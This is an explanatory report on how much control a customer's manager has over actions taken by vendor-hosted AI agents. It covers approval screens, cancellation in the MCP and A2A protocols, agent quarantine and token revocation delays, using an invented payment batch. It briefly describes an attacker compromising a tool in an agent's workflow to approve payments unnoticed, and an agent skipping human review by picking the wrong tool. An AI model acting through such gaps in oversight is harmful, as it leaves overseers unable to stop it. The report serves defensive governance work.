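# Vendor-hosted services and the limits of managerial control over automated actions

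## What does a manager approve when the system belongs to a vendor?

Companies now deliver most business software as a vendor-hosted service. The software runs on computers that the vendor owns or rents, and the customer reaches it over a network, usually through a web browser. The vendor is the company that operates the service, and the customer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, for example to run a payroll or pay suppliers. In European Union law on AI, the developer or supplier of a system is its "provider" and the organisation using it is the "deployer".

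Ordinary hosted software follows a procedure set in advance, whereas an AI agent works out the steps itself and carries them out with software tools, such as a connection that lets it change a record or send a payment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, 2026) defines an agent as an AI model, typically a large language model, combined with tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents and classes 13 of them as enterprise workflow agents, meaning platforms for automating business tasks.

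An organisation that does not want an agent to act unchecked can require an approval, which is a person's recorded consent for a proposed action or class of actions to go ahead. The manager is the person in the customer's organisation with the authority to give it. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), grades agents from level 0, where the system only supplies information, to level 5, where people look at the results afterwards. At level 2, a person reviews a plan before the agent executes it.

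*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. The user sets the aim, and the agent chooses the means and can change them as new information comes in. The manager's consent therefore covers only the intended result and whatever details the vendor's screen displays, and leaves the execution to a system that another company runs.

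Suppose a finance manager approves a batch of 1,200 supplier payments proposed by a vendor-hosted agent. The agent releases two payments a second, so the batch takes ten minutes. A quarter of the payments, spread evenly through the batch, list the wrong bank account.

The case is invented, but the six cyber security agencies warn about a similar scenario, in which an organisation lets an agent manage procurement approvals, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many of the uses vendors now sell them for.

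### Authority and technical control

The finance manager has the right to approve the batch or call it off, but may not be able to stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control that people conflate in everyday speech. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. Institutional control depends on technical control, which does little good unless someone is in a position to decide when to use it.

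The paper is mostly about the laboratories that build the most advanced AI, where the switch exists and the worry is that nobody is in a position to use it. A manager who relies on a vendor can have the opposite problem. The manager has clear authority, often down to a written spending limit, but the vendor controls the switch, so the manager can only ask the vendor to stop a batch that is already running.

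CoSAI divides responsibilities in the same way. For platforms on which customers build agents, the customer supplies the "override policies" and escalation rules, and the platform company supplies the "override mechanisms" and monitoring dashboards. CoSAI also makes immediate human intervention a critical requirement for every autonomous agent, and assigns the job of building it to the application's developer. For a vendor-hosted application, that developer is normally the vendor, so the customer can have an excellent policy on when to halt a payment run but no means of halting it.

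*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that the organisation that authorises an action and bears its consequences should decide whether it happens, even when another company runs the system. Wang's reason is that the company behind the model does not know the customer's contracts, its internal approval chain or what a mistake would cost it. Wang accepts the main counterargument, that developers of the most capable models often see dangers in them before anyone else, and would leave those developers strong authority over releasing the models. The argument about who should decide is persuasive for actions such as supplier payments, where the customer bears the financial risk. However, it gives the customer no new means of acting on its decision. Wang proposes another layer of software for reviewing and recording actions, which somebody would have to build and connect.

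Technical control over an approved action comes in three forms, and different parties may hold them.

- To stop an action is to halt it while it is under way or to prevent its remaining steps. In the payments case, a stop keeps back whatever the agent has not yet released.
- To reverse an action is to restore the earlier state, or to come as near to it as possible, after the action has taken effect. Often nobody can erase the original, and the remedy is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund.
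- To reroute is to have a person, another model or another supplier handle the decision or task. The finance manager might want the accounts staff to check and send the rest of the batch by hand.

Having one of these powers does not guarantee having the others. A vendor may be able to freeze its agent at once but be unable to recover money that has already reached a stranger's account. A customer may be able to pay suppliers by another route while the original batch is still running, so some suppliers could be paid twice. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that meaningful control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. The weaker the power to reverse an action, the more important the power to stop it and the control points, which are the places between approval and effect where someone can halt or alter the action.

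### Four hosting arrangements

How much of this a customer can do alone depends first on whose computers run the software. The usual terms come from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), a paper for the US standards agency. It defines three types of cloud service, partly by listing what the consumer "does not manage or control" in each.

A customer keeps the most control when the software runs on its own machines. Its staff can end the program, disconnect it from the network or restore yesterday's copy of the database without the vendor's permission. Location alone does not guarantee this control. Mell and Grance note that a third party may own and manage a private cloud, which serves a single organisation, even when it is on that organisation's premises.

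The next arrangement is a model that runs in a cloud account the customer controls. The customer rents computing power and installs the rest. Mell and Grance call this infrastructure as a service, in which the customer controls the operating systems, storage and applications but not the underlying hardware. CoSAI's examples include openly available models such as Llama and Mistral. The customer can shut down the rented machine at any time, but it also has to provide the safeguards, monitoring and expertise. A common variant is the managed model platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock, where the customer builds the application and the cloud company runs the model. The customer can choose among models, train some of them further, and stop its own application from acting on a model's output, but the cloud company controls the computers that run the model.

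The customer gives up much more control with a vendor-hosted application. Under Mell and Grance's definition of software as a service, the consumer does not control the network, servers, operating systems, storage or "even individual application capabilities", except possibly for limited configuration settings. According to CoSAI, whose examples include ServiceNow's AI agents and Salesforce's Einstein, the customer controls its business rules, its workflow design and the application's configuration. The vendor controls the application's design, its safety systems and the orchestration, the software that determines what runs when. The application's developer even controls the written instructions for how an agent plans its work and when it calls a tool.

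A customer of such a service therefore has whatever stop button the vendor chose to build and show. Microsoft states in its guidance on shared responsibility for AI that security duties generally rest with whoever performs the task, and that an AI provider "might choose to expose" controls to the customer as settings. Microsoft nonetheless recommends that organisations begin with hosted applications, because these require the least responsibility and expertise from the customer. Microsoft sells such applications, but the advice is reasonable for a firm with no AI engineers. Cost also favours hosted services. The law firm RPC writes in *AI-as-a-service* (2026) that building many AI tools from scratch is prohibitively expensive, so most of the AI that businesses buy involves models that third parties built and host.

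The customer's position is weakest when the vendor-hosted application calls another company's model. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, carries out tasks across Outlook, Teams, Excel and other Microsoft programs, and Microsoft states that it uses models from the AI company Anthropic to do so. Anthropic is here a subprocessor, a third party that helps a vendor deliver its service and may process the customer's data.

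The customer keeps one control over this arrangement, a setting that turns Anthropic's models on or off across the organisation. From January 2026 Microsoft switched the models on by default for most commercial customers, but left them off by default in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association countries and the United Kingdom. Only someone with the organisation's "global administrator" role can change the setting, and a finance manager is unlikely to have that role. Switching the models off to halt one bad batch would also stop the organisation's other uses of them, and could disable features that depend on them.

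Many vendors probably depend on another company's model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of those agents come from the companies that make the models, so the figure overstates how often a second company is involved. But other vendors will usually be customers of one of those companies.

This ordering describes what each arrangement makes possible, and a particular customer may not fit it. A firm that runs an agent on its own server but has nobody on duty who knows how to shut it down may lose more payments than a firm whose vendor provides a well-placed pause button.

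### The supply chain behind the vendor

The fourth arrangement is the simplest case of an algorithmic supply chain, which *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes as several organisations, linked by flows of data, that together produce what an AI system does. The paper starts from the older problem of "many hands", in which it may be impossible to hold any one person responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, pointing out that software usually comes from groups and organisations, which build in components made by others.

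In Nissenbaum's day, the many hands behind a system finished their work and shipped a product. Cobbe and colleagues argue that hosted services changed this, because each supplier now keeps running its own part. The customer's application sends a request to the supplier's system, which runs the computation on infrastructure the supplier owns or manages, "under their control" as Cobbe and colleagues put it, and returns the result. A customer can therefore use a service for its own business purposes without ever possessing it.

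A large supplier in such a chain has many customers and can withstand losing one, whereas a customer may be unable to operate without that supplier. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the imbalance of power between them to this unequal dependence and to suppliers' standard contracts, which smaller customers, at least, cannot negotiate. The supplier often has suppliers of its own, since most specialist AI companies rent their computing from a bigger company. Some companies also appear in the same chain more than once, for example by both hosting the application and supplying a model. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that typically no single actor controls the whole chain.

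The companies behind a vendor's service can also change. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues cited OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a company that ran exclusively on Microsoft's cloud. Berry (2026) reports in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* that by June 2026 Microsoft had made OpenAI a subprocessor for certain Copilot services, so OpenAI's own infrastructure could handle requests that run on Microsoft's by default. The product could have looked the same to a customer's staff while the work moved to another company's machines.

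Customers can see little of this. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor in the chain cannot see. An organisation generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps those companies' own suppliers, but may know nothing beyond that. Published lists help somewhat. Microsoft, for example, names the subprocessors authorised to handle customers' data and lets customers subscribe to changes. Such lists show which companies are involved, but not whether those companies could halt a task or would take a call from someone who is not their client.

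A vendor's knowledge is limited too, because a company that supplies a model to thousands of businesses cannot know what each of them does with it. Cobbe and colleagues therefore argue that in many cases nobody knows enough about both the making and the use of a system to manage the risks reliably. Their argument is conceptual, based on earlier research and on how the large cloud companies organise their services, and they did not measure how much of the supply chain real customers can see. Three years later, Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft helped to fund, applied the argument to agents. They describe a chain that runs from the developer of a model, through the firms that adapt it, to the user and then to the person affected, with no single entity in control of the whole chain. An agent can also use other AI systems as assistants while it works, so the chain behind a task may include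 companies that nobody had chosen when the manager approved it.

Reed and colleagues also take up a principle from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that accountability makes sense only where the same party has both the knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. In a hosted payment run, the knowledge and the control can easily sit with different parties. The finance manager is well placed to recognise a supplier's wrong bank account but may have no way to hold the batch. The vendor's engineers can hold it, but to them it looks like any other batch that a customer has approved.

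## Who holds each control between the approval and its effect?

Several pieces of software must act in turn before the finance manager's approval moves any money. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes the usual sequence. An agent interprets a request as a goal, refines the goal into a plan, translates the plan into calls to software tools, and turns each call into a specific operation, such as a payment with an amount and a recipient.

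*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles between an approval and its effect. An application tracks the business task, the agent proposes an operation, a connector translates the proposal into a technical request, and another system executes the request and stores the result. One company may perform all four roles, or several may share them.

The table follows the batch of 1,200 payments through a vendor-hosted application that calls another company's model. The application reaches the customer's accounts with an access token, which lets software act on an account for a limited time. The payments then change the ledger of what the customer owes and has paid. This ledger is the system of record, the database that an organisation treats as authoritative.

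| Step | What happens | Who can normally halt or alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent reads the invoices and prepares a list of payments | The customer, through the agent's settings; the vendor, which designed the agent |
| Approval screen | The application displays the batch, or a summary of it, and asks for consent | The manager, by refusing; the vendor, which chooses what the screen displays |
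| Recorded approval | The application stores the consent and releases the batch | The vendor; the manager, if the vendor offers a way to withdraw consent |
| Vendor's queue | The batch waits for its turn on the vendor's computers | The vendor; the customer, if the vendor offers a cancel command |
| Call to the model | The application sends instructions and data to the model, which returns the next step | The vendor and the model company; the customer, if it has a setting that turns the model off |
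| Call to a tool | The application presents the access token and requests a payment | The vendor; the company that runs the tool; an administrator who can revoke the token |
| Change in the system of record | The ledger marks the invoices as paid | Whoever administers the ledger, which may be the customer or yet another vendor |
| Effect outside the company | The bank sends the money to the recipient | The bank; the customer can usually only ask |

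The manager's own control is mostly in the first three rows. The customer may have some control in later rows, but an administrator in the IT department usually holds it. That administrator can revoke a token or restrict an account, but may not know that a payment run is going wrong. A particular vendor may offer its customers more or less control than this.

### The steps in a real product

A customer using OpenAI's workspace agents, for example, can trace most of these steps. An organisation builds the agents inside ChatGPT and connects them to applications such as Slack or SharePoint. OpenAI supplies both the model and the platform, so the chain has one fewer company than the one in the table.

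By default, an agent must ask a person before each "write action", such as sending a message or editing a record. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* says that for some apps, the person who builds the agent can change this setting to "Never ask" or write a custom rule for particular actions. Builders can also restrict what an action can do, for example by allowing email only to addresses at one company. The organisation's administrators choose which apps and actions its agents can use at all, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). A manager who only receives the approval requests has none of these controls.

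Another program can also start an agent, for instance when a supplier submits a form. The request then joins OpenAI's queue. OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs* documents one command that starts a run and another that reads its status, such as "queued" or "in progress", but no command that cancels it. OpenAI's immediate reply to the program confirms only that the request has arrived. OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026) tells customers to check the result at its destination, such as the document or ticket the agent was supposed to update.

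The access token determines whose authority the agent uses. An OpenAI agent can act through the account of the person running it or through the agent's own shared account. Agents in Slack generally need a shared account, because Slack cannot pause a run while each person logs in. OpenAI warns that if a builder connects a personal account as the shared account, colleagues may be able to act through it. A shared token is also a less precise control, because revoking it to stop one bad task would cut off everyone else who uses that connection.

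Customers can monitor their agents through logs, but with a delay. OpenAI delivers its compliance logs in windows of roughly ten minutes and says 99% of events appear in under 30 minutes. The finance manager's ten-minute batch could therefore finish before any of its payments appeared in the log. The log would be useful for an audit, but too late to help anyone halt the batch.

At the last step, the people involved may not know whether there is still anything to stop. Zhang and colleagues describe a payment request that goes to another company's system, but the reply is lost. Neither the customer nor the vendor knows whether the money has moved, and trying again could pay the supplier twice. To prevent similar duplication in its own queue, OpenAI lets a program attach a key to each request, so that repeating the request with the same key does not start a second run. But the key protects only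 the start of the run, so a payment the agent makes later needs separate protection in the payment system.

### Why the executed action can differ from the approved one

A manager who had to approve 1,200 payments one at a time would soon stop reading them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this "approval fatigue" and describes a common remedy, in which software blocks dangerous actions, lets low-risk ones through and asks a person about the rest. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. In effect, someone approves a class of actions in advance. If a harmful payment is classed as low-risk, nobody sees it before it runs.

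Consent can also cover a period of time. In September, Microsoft (2026) listed an approval feature for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, and described it as still in development. When an agent tries to use a tool that the builder has marked as sensitive, such as one that processes payments, a person can approve the call, deny it or "approve for the session". The last option avoids further interruptions, but presumably also allows later calls whose details the person has not seen.

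Microsoft's feature is meant to work regardless of the agent's instructions, which makes it more dependable than a design in which the model decides when to involve a person. Oracle's *Run and Test Human Approval in the AI Agent* describes an expenses agent with one tool for approving a report automatically and another for requesting human approval. When a user enters the purchase of a $65 lamp, the agent selects the human approval tool, as Oracle intends. But if the model selected the wrong tool, the expense could go through without anyone reviewing it.

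Some products decide ordinary requests without a person. Microsoft also offers "AI approvals", in which an AI model applies the customer's business rules and approves or rejects requests itself, although people can still oversee the process and make the final decision in critical cases. A request marked "approved" may therefore never have been approved by a person.

Even when a manager examines a specific action, the facts can change before it runs. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer's AI agent that is allowed to approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim at $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The original approval was valid, but the claim now needs a senior person's consent.

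Checking the amount at the moment of payment would catch that change, but other changes leave the payment looking the same. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a company approves an invoice and then puts the supplier on a blocklist. The invoice number and the requested operation are unchanged, so software that checks only those details would let it through.

The finance manager's batch could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the approved list contains suppliers' names and amounts, and the software looks up each bank account only when it sends the payment. Anyone who edits a supplier's record while the batch is queued can redirect the money without altering the approved list.

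The approval screen can also omit known information. Bhadane and colleagues describe an application for commercial property insurance with three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. The agent condenses them into "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy, and a junior underwriter approves it from that summary. The underwriter is not senior enough to approve a policy of that size, but the software accepts the approval. Later, a senior underwriter reviews all three exceptions and gives a proper approval, but an inspector then reports a fourth.

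Some effects may not appear on any screen because they happen inside another system. A database can contain a trigger, a rule that automatically makes a further change whenever a certain record changes. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a company approves changing an invoice's status to "paid", and a trigger adds a notification that nobody approved. The database reports success because it made the requested change. Preventing the notification would require someone who knows about the trigger and has permission to alter it, and that person may work for neither the vendor nor the manager's department.

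These examples are invented. Both papers propose software to close the gap, and *Runtime Control for AI Agents* has at least one author who works for a vendor of such tools. Neither paper measures how often businesses execute something materially different from what a manager approved, but the mechanisms are ordinary features of business software, so the risk is realistic.

An agent can also change after someone has given it a standing approval, which weakens that approval. OpenAI lets colleagues with editing rights rewrite a shared agent's instructions and publish a new version, and a vendor can update the underlying model. A finance manager who agreed to automatic payments below a certain amount may have tested a different version of the agent from the one now making the payments.

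### Autonomy and approval across 30 agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index provides the broadest evidence on how vendors arrange these controls. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 agents from 95 candidates, looking for products that could carry out general tasks with little supervision. They recorded 45 fields of information about each agent, including approval requirements, monitoring and the underlying model, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025.

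Staufer and colleagues used only public information, such as product documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. A second annotator reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The researchers found no information for 227 fields, so the Index is a better guide to what vendors disclose than to what their products can do.

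The Index grades autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the work, at level 4 the user approves what the agent proposes, and at level 5 the user only observes. Enterprise agents often have more autonomy in use than during design. People building an agent choose its triggers, permitted actions and limits, sometimes with an AI assistant's help. Once the agent is in use, an incoming email or a database change can start it, and it often runs at levels 3 to 5. Staufer and colleagues list six products that can carry out tasks without human involvement during execution, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, Google Gemini Enterprise and IBM watsonx.

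For these products, the most important approval may be the one that puts the agent into service, which is the broadest form of approval for a class of actions. The person who gives it sees the agent's instructions and perhaps some test results, but none of the payments the agent will later make or the messages it will send.

In the Index, three agents for software developers asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents offered a mode for watching critical actions live. Most agents had some documented way to pause or stop them, but a customer who cannot see a run will struggle to stop it in time. For many enterprise agents, the researchers could not tell from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

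Nearly all the agents rely on the same three families of models, so a fault or outage at one model company could affect many vendors' products at once. Nine of the 30 agents reduce this dependence by letting the user choose among model providers. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They argue more generally that a company near the start of a supply chain has influence over everyone further along it, including customers it never deals with directly. Their search started from 36 model makers and could not include private deals, so the map is most complete around the largest companies and may miss many of the smaller suppliers behind a business application.

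Control over an agent is split among the model maker, the platform and the customer, but the split differs by product. Staufer and colleagues note that OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells software for marketing, sales and customer service, controls the orchestration of its Breeze agents but leaves much of their design to customers and relies on another company's models. Neither OpenAI nor HubSpot has much control over the outside tools its agents use.

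### HubSpot's Breeze agents

The Index examines HubSpot's Breeze in detail as an example of an enterprise product. Customers built agents by filling in a template. An agent operated at levels 1 to 3 while the customer was building it, but at level 5 when a change in the data triggered it automatically. The builder chose whether actions needed approval, and the default was to require it, but automatically triggered agents could work in the background without it. HubSpot selected the model automatically and supported only OpenAI's models.

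Staufer and colleagues conclude that the platform and the customer jointly produce the finished agent, and that neither fully controls or can see the other's contribution. Breeze agents worked mainly on internal databases and the organisation's own tools, which the researchers saw as one natural safeguard because a mistake would have limited effects outside the organisation.

That safeguard has since weakened. By October 2026, customers could connect agents to external systems through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to tools, as HubSpot's *Create and customize agents in the agent builder* explains. HubSpot's *Create workflows in Agent Hub*, updated in November, describes workflows that a Slack message or a Google Sheet can set off. These workflows can include agents and create tasks in other companies' products, such as Asana and Jira. A customer can turn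 off a workflow in HubSpot, but any task it has already created in Jira is in a system that HubSpot does not run.

Customers also have some controls inside HubSpot. According to HubSpot's *Run agents and review output*, custom agents can only read customer records until someone turns on permission to change them. Runs waiting for consent appear in an inbox under "Needs approval". A switch called "Review before running this tool" makes workflows wait for approval before an agent updates a customer record. But HubSpot's *Use assistants and agents in Breeze studio* states that customers cannot edit the default instructions of HubSpot's pre-built agents or remove their default tools.

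The review switch may not cover everything that follows from an agent's work. HubSpot's *Run agents using workflows* describes how a later workflow step can use an agent's answer to update a record. Because the workflow makes that change rather than the agent, a review attached to the agent's own writing tool might never be triggered. HubSpot limits this type of step to 500 runs a day, which caps the number of mistakes but does not check whether any answer is correct.

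The manager who approves an action may also have no control over the permissions it depends on. When a HubSpot workflow runs an agent automatically, the agent uses the permissions of its owner, who may be a colleague in another department. To narrow what the agent can reach, the manager would need to ask that colleague or one of the organisation's HubSpot administrators.

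## Who can stop an action that has been approved?

When a finance manager sees a payment run going wrong, a vendor-hosted service can offer several ways to stop it. Someone might cancel the task, pause the agent or switch off every agent in the company. An administrator might withdraw the agent's permission to use the payment system, or set the payment system to refuse its requests. If none of these is available, the customer has to ask the vendor to step in. Different people hold these controls, and each control can leave something running.

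| Kind of stop | Who can normally use it | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel one task | The person who started or approved it, if the product has a cancel command | Any step that another system has already accepted |
| Pause or block one agent | The agent's owner or an administrator | In some products, a run that is already under way |
| Disable all agents | A senior administrator | Older agents that the setting does not cover |
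| Withdraw the agent's permission | An administrator of the customer's sign-in system | Anything the agent can do with an access token it already has |
| Block the agent at the receiving system | Whoever administers that system, such as the ledger or the bank | The agent itself, which may keep sending requests |
| Ask the vendor to intervene | Anyone who can reach the vendor's support staff | Everything, until someone at the vendor acts |

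### How fast a stop needs to be

The finance manager's batch sends 120 payments a minute, 30 of them to the wrong account. Suppose someone notices the problem after three minutes, the manager takes two minutes to decide, and the stop takes one minute to take effect. In those six minutes, the batch sends 720 payments, 180 of them to the wrong account. The stop prevents the remaining 480, including 120 wrong ones.

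Five of those six minutes pass before anyone presses a button. Even an instant stop would come after 600 payments, 150 of them wrong. Noticing the error two minutes earlier would save more money than making the stop instant.

The batch takes ten minutes, so a stop that needs five minutes or more to take effect saves nothing. A customer who relies on delayed logs, such as OpenAI's, would probably need more than three minutes to notice.

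### What vendors document

In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Another four could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, a platform for building automated workflows. The researchers did not place the remaining six in either group.

HubSpot's customers can now turn off a workflow. Other products may have an undocumented way to stop an action, but someone with five minutes to halt a payment run is unlikely to find it.

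Some enterprise platforms offered only a way to stop all agents or to withdraw the agent from service. Either would be a drastic response to one bad batch, because it could interrupt other work.

Five of the 30 agents gave users little opportunity to step in during a task. Staufer and colleagues name Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, which operate a web browser for the user. Users cannot easily redirect either one until it finishes the task. Twelve of the 30 either had no usage monitoring or only notified users who reached a usage limit. Customers using those products may take longer to notice a problem than to stop it.

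### Whether a cancellation request is binding

When the work is running on another company's computers, a cancel button can only send a request to stop. Two common standards govern such requests. The Model Context Protocol covers those sent to an agent's tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers those sent between agents, which different companies may have built. In the Index, 20 of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, and six, all enterprise platforms, supported A2A.

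In the Model Context Protocol, the client is the software that makes a request, and the server is the software that carries it out. In the payments example, the client is the vendor's application and the server belongs to the payment tool. The finance manager is neither, so the manager's cancellation has to go through the vendor's application to reach the payment tool.

The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) states that a server "should" stop processing a request when the client cancels it. In technical standards, "should" is weaker than "must" and allows exceptions. The server may ignore the cancellation if it does not recognise the request, has already finished the work or cannot cancel it. When the two communicate over the web, the client cancels by closing the connection on which it was waiting for a reply. The server must treat this as a cancellation, but the instruction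 to stop work is still only a "should".

A cancellation can also reach the server after it has finished the work, or even sent its reply. The client should then ignore any reply that arrives after it cancels. This is harmless for a search, but after a payment the ignored reply might have been the vendor's only immediate confirmation that the money had moved.

Longer jobs, such as a batch of payments, can use an extension called Tasks, which the Model Context Protocol project separated from its core standard in July 2026. The server gives the client an ID for the job, which the client uses to check progress or request cancellation. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* states that a server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". It only has to acknowledge the request. The job's status can remain "working" after that acknowledgement and later change to "completed".

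The client may delete its record of the job as soon as it requests cancellation, and it need not check the status again. An application could follow these rules and still report the batch as stopped to the finance manager while the payments continued. A more careful application would display "cancellation requested" and keep checking until the server confirmed the outcome.

Such loose rules are defensible because no protocol can call back a bank transfer, and a server that had to drop every job as soon as a client asked might leave a database half changed. The rules suit a tool that cancels jobs on request whenever it safely can, but a customer cannot learn from them whether a particular payment tool does so.

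The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives no firmer assurance. It includes a Cancel Task operation, but it also defines a "TaskNotCancelableError" for attempts that cannot succeed. An explicit error is more useful to a manager than a mere acknowledgement of the request, because it shows that someone needs to try another way to stop the action. A2A also lets agents cooperate without revealing their plans or tools to each other, so the company that requests the cancellation has to rely on the status that the other company's agent reports.

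Google's Gemini Enterprise, a platform for running business agents, accepts cancellation requests through A2A. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference entry for programmers, describes the command's effect conditionally: "If supported one should expect no more task updates for the task." That sentence describes the messages the customer will receive, and a task that kept running without sending updates would look the same to the customer as one that had stopped.

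### Pausing one agent or all of them

Microsoft documents several ways to take an agent out of use. In Copilot Studio, an administrator can quarantine a single agent, which people can then still see but cannot use. Three kinds of administrator can send the quarantine command, and they need the agent's ID, the ID of the environment it runs in, and a registered application with permission to send the command. An administrator who has prepared all this could act within a minute or two, but one who has to look up the procedure during a payment run would probably take longer.

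For older agents that Microsoft calls classic chatbots, the quarantine command returns a success code, but the chatbot stays available. An administrator who relied on that code would wrongly believe that the chatbot was unavailable.

The Microsoft 365 admin center has a separate "block" control that prevents everyone in the organisation from using an agent. Its effect depends on the platform used to build the agent. Microsoft states that blocking a Copilot Studio agent affects it in Copilot and in other programs such as Outlook and Teams. Blocking an agent built in SharePoint or on Microsoft's Foundry development platform affects it only in Copilot Chat. A Foundry agent that employees reach through the company's own website would presumably keep working.

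Microsoft describes both controls mainly in terms of people's access to an agent, but many enterprise agents start automatically, with no one using them. A customer would need to test whether quarantining or blocking such an agent also stops a run already in progress.

A customer can also restrict the agent's identity, the account it uses to sign in to other systems. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, an administrator can disable one agent's identity, disable the "blueprint" from which the organisation creates a group of similar identities, or apply a policy that denies new access tokens to all agent identities. The first two require at least the Agent ID Administrator role, while the policy requires a Conditional Access Administrator and a particular licence. The manager who approved the payments is unlikely to have either role.

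Microsoft recommends, even for incidents, first running the policy in "report-only" mode, which shows what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The caution is understandable, because the policy could disrupt every agent in the organisation, and Microsoft warns that some features may "fail quietly" and leave the help desk to work out why. But a trial during a ten-minute payment run would use up the time in which the policy could help, so an organisation that wants this option in an emergency has to do the trial beforehand.

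Even this policy may not cover every agent. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry could register agents as ordinary applications, without an agent identity. Those agents come under the organisation's rules for applications, so an administrator who disabled "all agent identities" could leave them running.

Deletion is a poor substitute for these controls. Microsoft notes that its clean-up of identities can lag by hours or days after an administrator deletes the blueprint they are based on. Disabling an identity is also easier to undo if the alarm was false.

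### How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

Disabling an agent's identity prevents it from obtaining new access tokens, but the agent may already have one. A sign-in service issues each token with an expiry time and a digital signature. In many systems, the service that receives the token verifies these details itself, without checking with the sign-in service that the permission is still valid. The agent may therefore be able to keep using the token until it expires.

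Microsoft Entra ID, the sign-in service for Microsoft's business products, issues access tokens that last one hour by default. An administrator can disable a user's account and revoke the refresh tokens, which software uses to obtain new access tokens. But Microsoft states that in applications that rely on access tokens, the user keeps access until the current token expires. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the German security company ERNW, reports that this can take up to 90 minutes.

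If the payments agent obtained an hour-long token as the batch began, that token would have 55 minutes left when the manager decided to stop. Withdrawing the permission would not stop any payments, so all 1,200 would go out, including 300 to the wrong account. If the agent had an older token that happened to expire eight minutes into the run, it would have sent 960 payments by then.

Shorter-lived tokens would narrow the gap, but Microsoft tried them and found that they made its services less reliable and more irritating to use "without eliminating risks". The receiving system could instead check every token with the sign-in service. According to ERNW, Microsoft decided that so many extra checks would cost too much.

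Microsoft addresses this with continuous access evaluation, which has been generally available since January 2022. When an administrator disables an account or revokes its refresh tokens, Entra notifies the receiving service, which can then refuse a token that has not yet expired. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that it may take up to 15 minutes.

ERNW measured the delay for four Microsoft services. It triggered each type of event three times and tried the token every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint Online and Teams mostly refused it within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, often took up to five minutes. The delay for Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to data across Microsoft's products, ranged from a few seconds to several minutes. Three measurements per event are too few for precise estimates, as ERNW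 acknowledges, but they show that the delay varies greatly between services.

The table applies these systems' delays to the finance manager's batch, again allowing five minutes to notice the error and decide. None of them is a payment system, so the results are only a rough guide.

| Delay before the stop works | Payments sent | Wrong payments sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 150 |
| 40 seconds, the slower end for SharePoint and Teams | 680 | 170 |
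| 1 minute, as in the original example | 720 | 180 |
| 5 minutes, the slower end for Exchange Online | 1,200 | 300 |
| 15 minutes, the longest delay Microsoft mentions | 1,200 | 300 |
| 1 hour, the default life of a token | 1,200 | 300 |

Early revocation also covers fewer services than its name might suggest. ERNW obtained tokens for 780 of Microsoft's own services and could inspect 740 of them. Only 33, or about 4.5%, carried the marker that shows support for the feature. Even when a service supports early revocation, the software requesting the token has to request the feature too, and some of Microsoft's own programs regularly did not. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reviews ERNW's findings, then reports a search of a month of sign-ins at a small organisation, which found 38 that used such tokens, across three applications. It concludes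 that the feature is much less widespread than many administrators probably assume.

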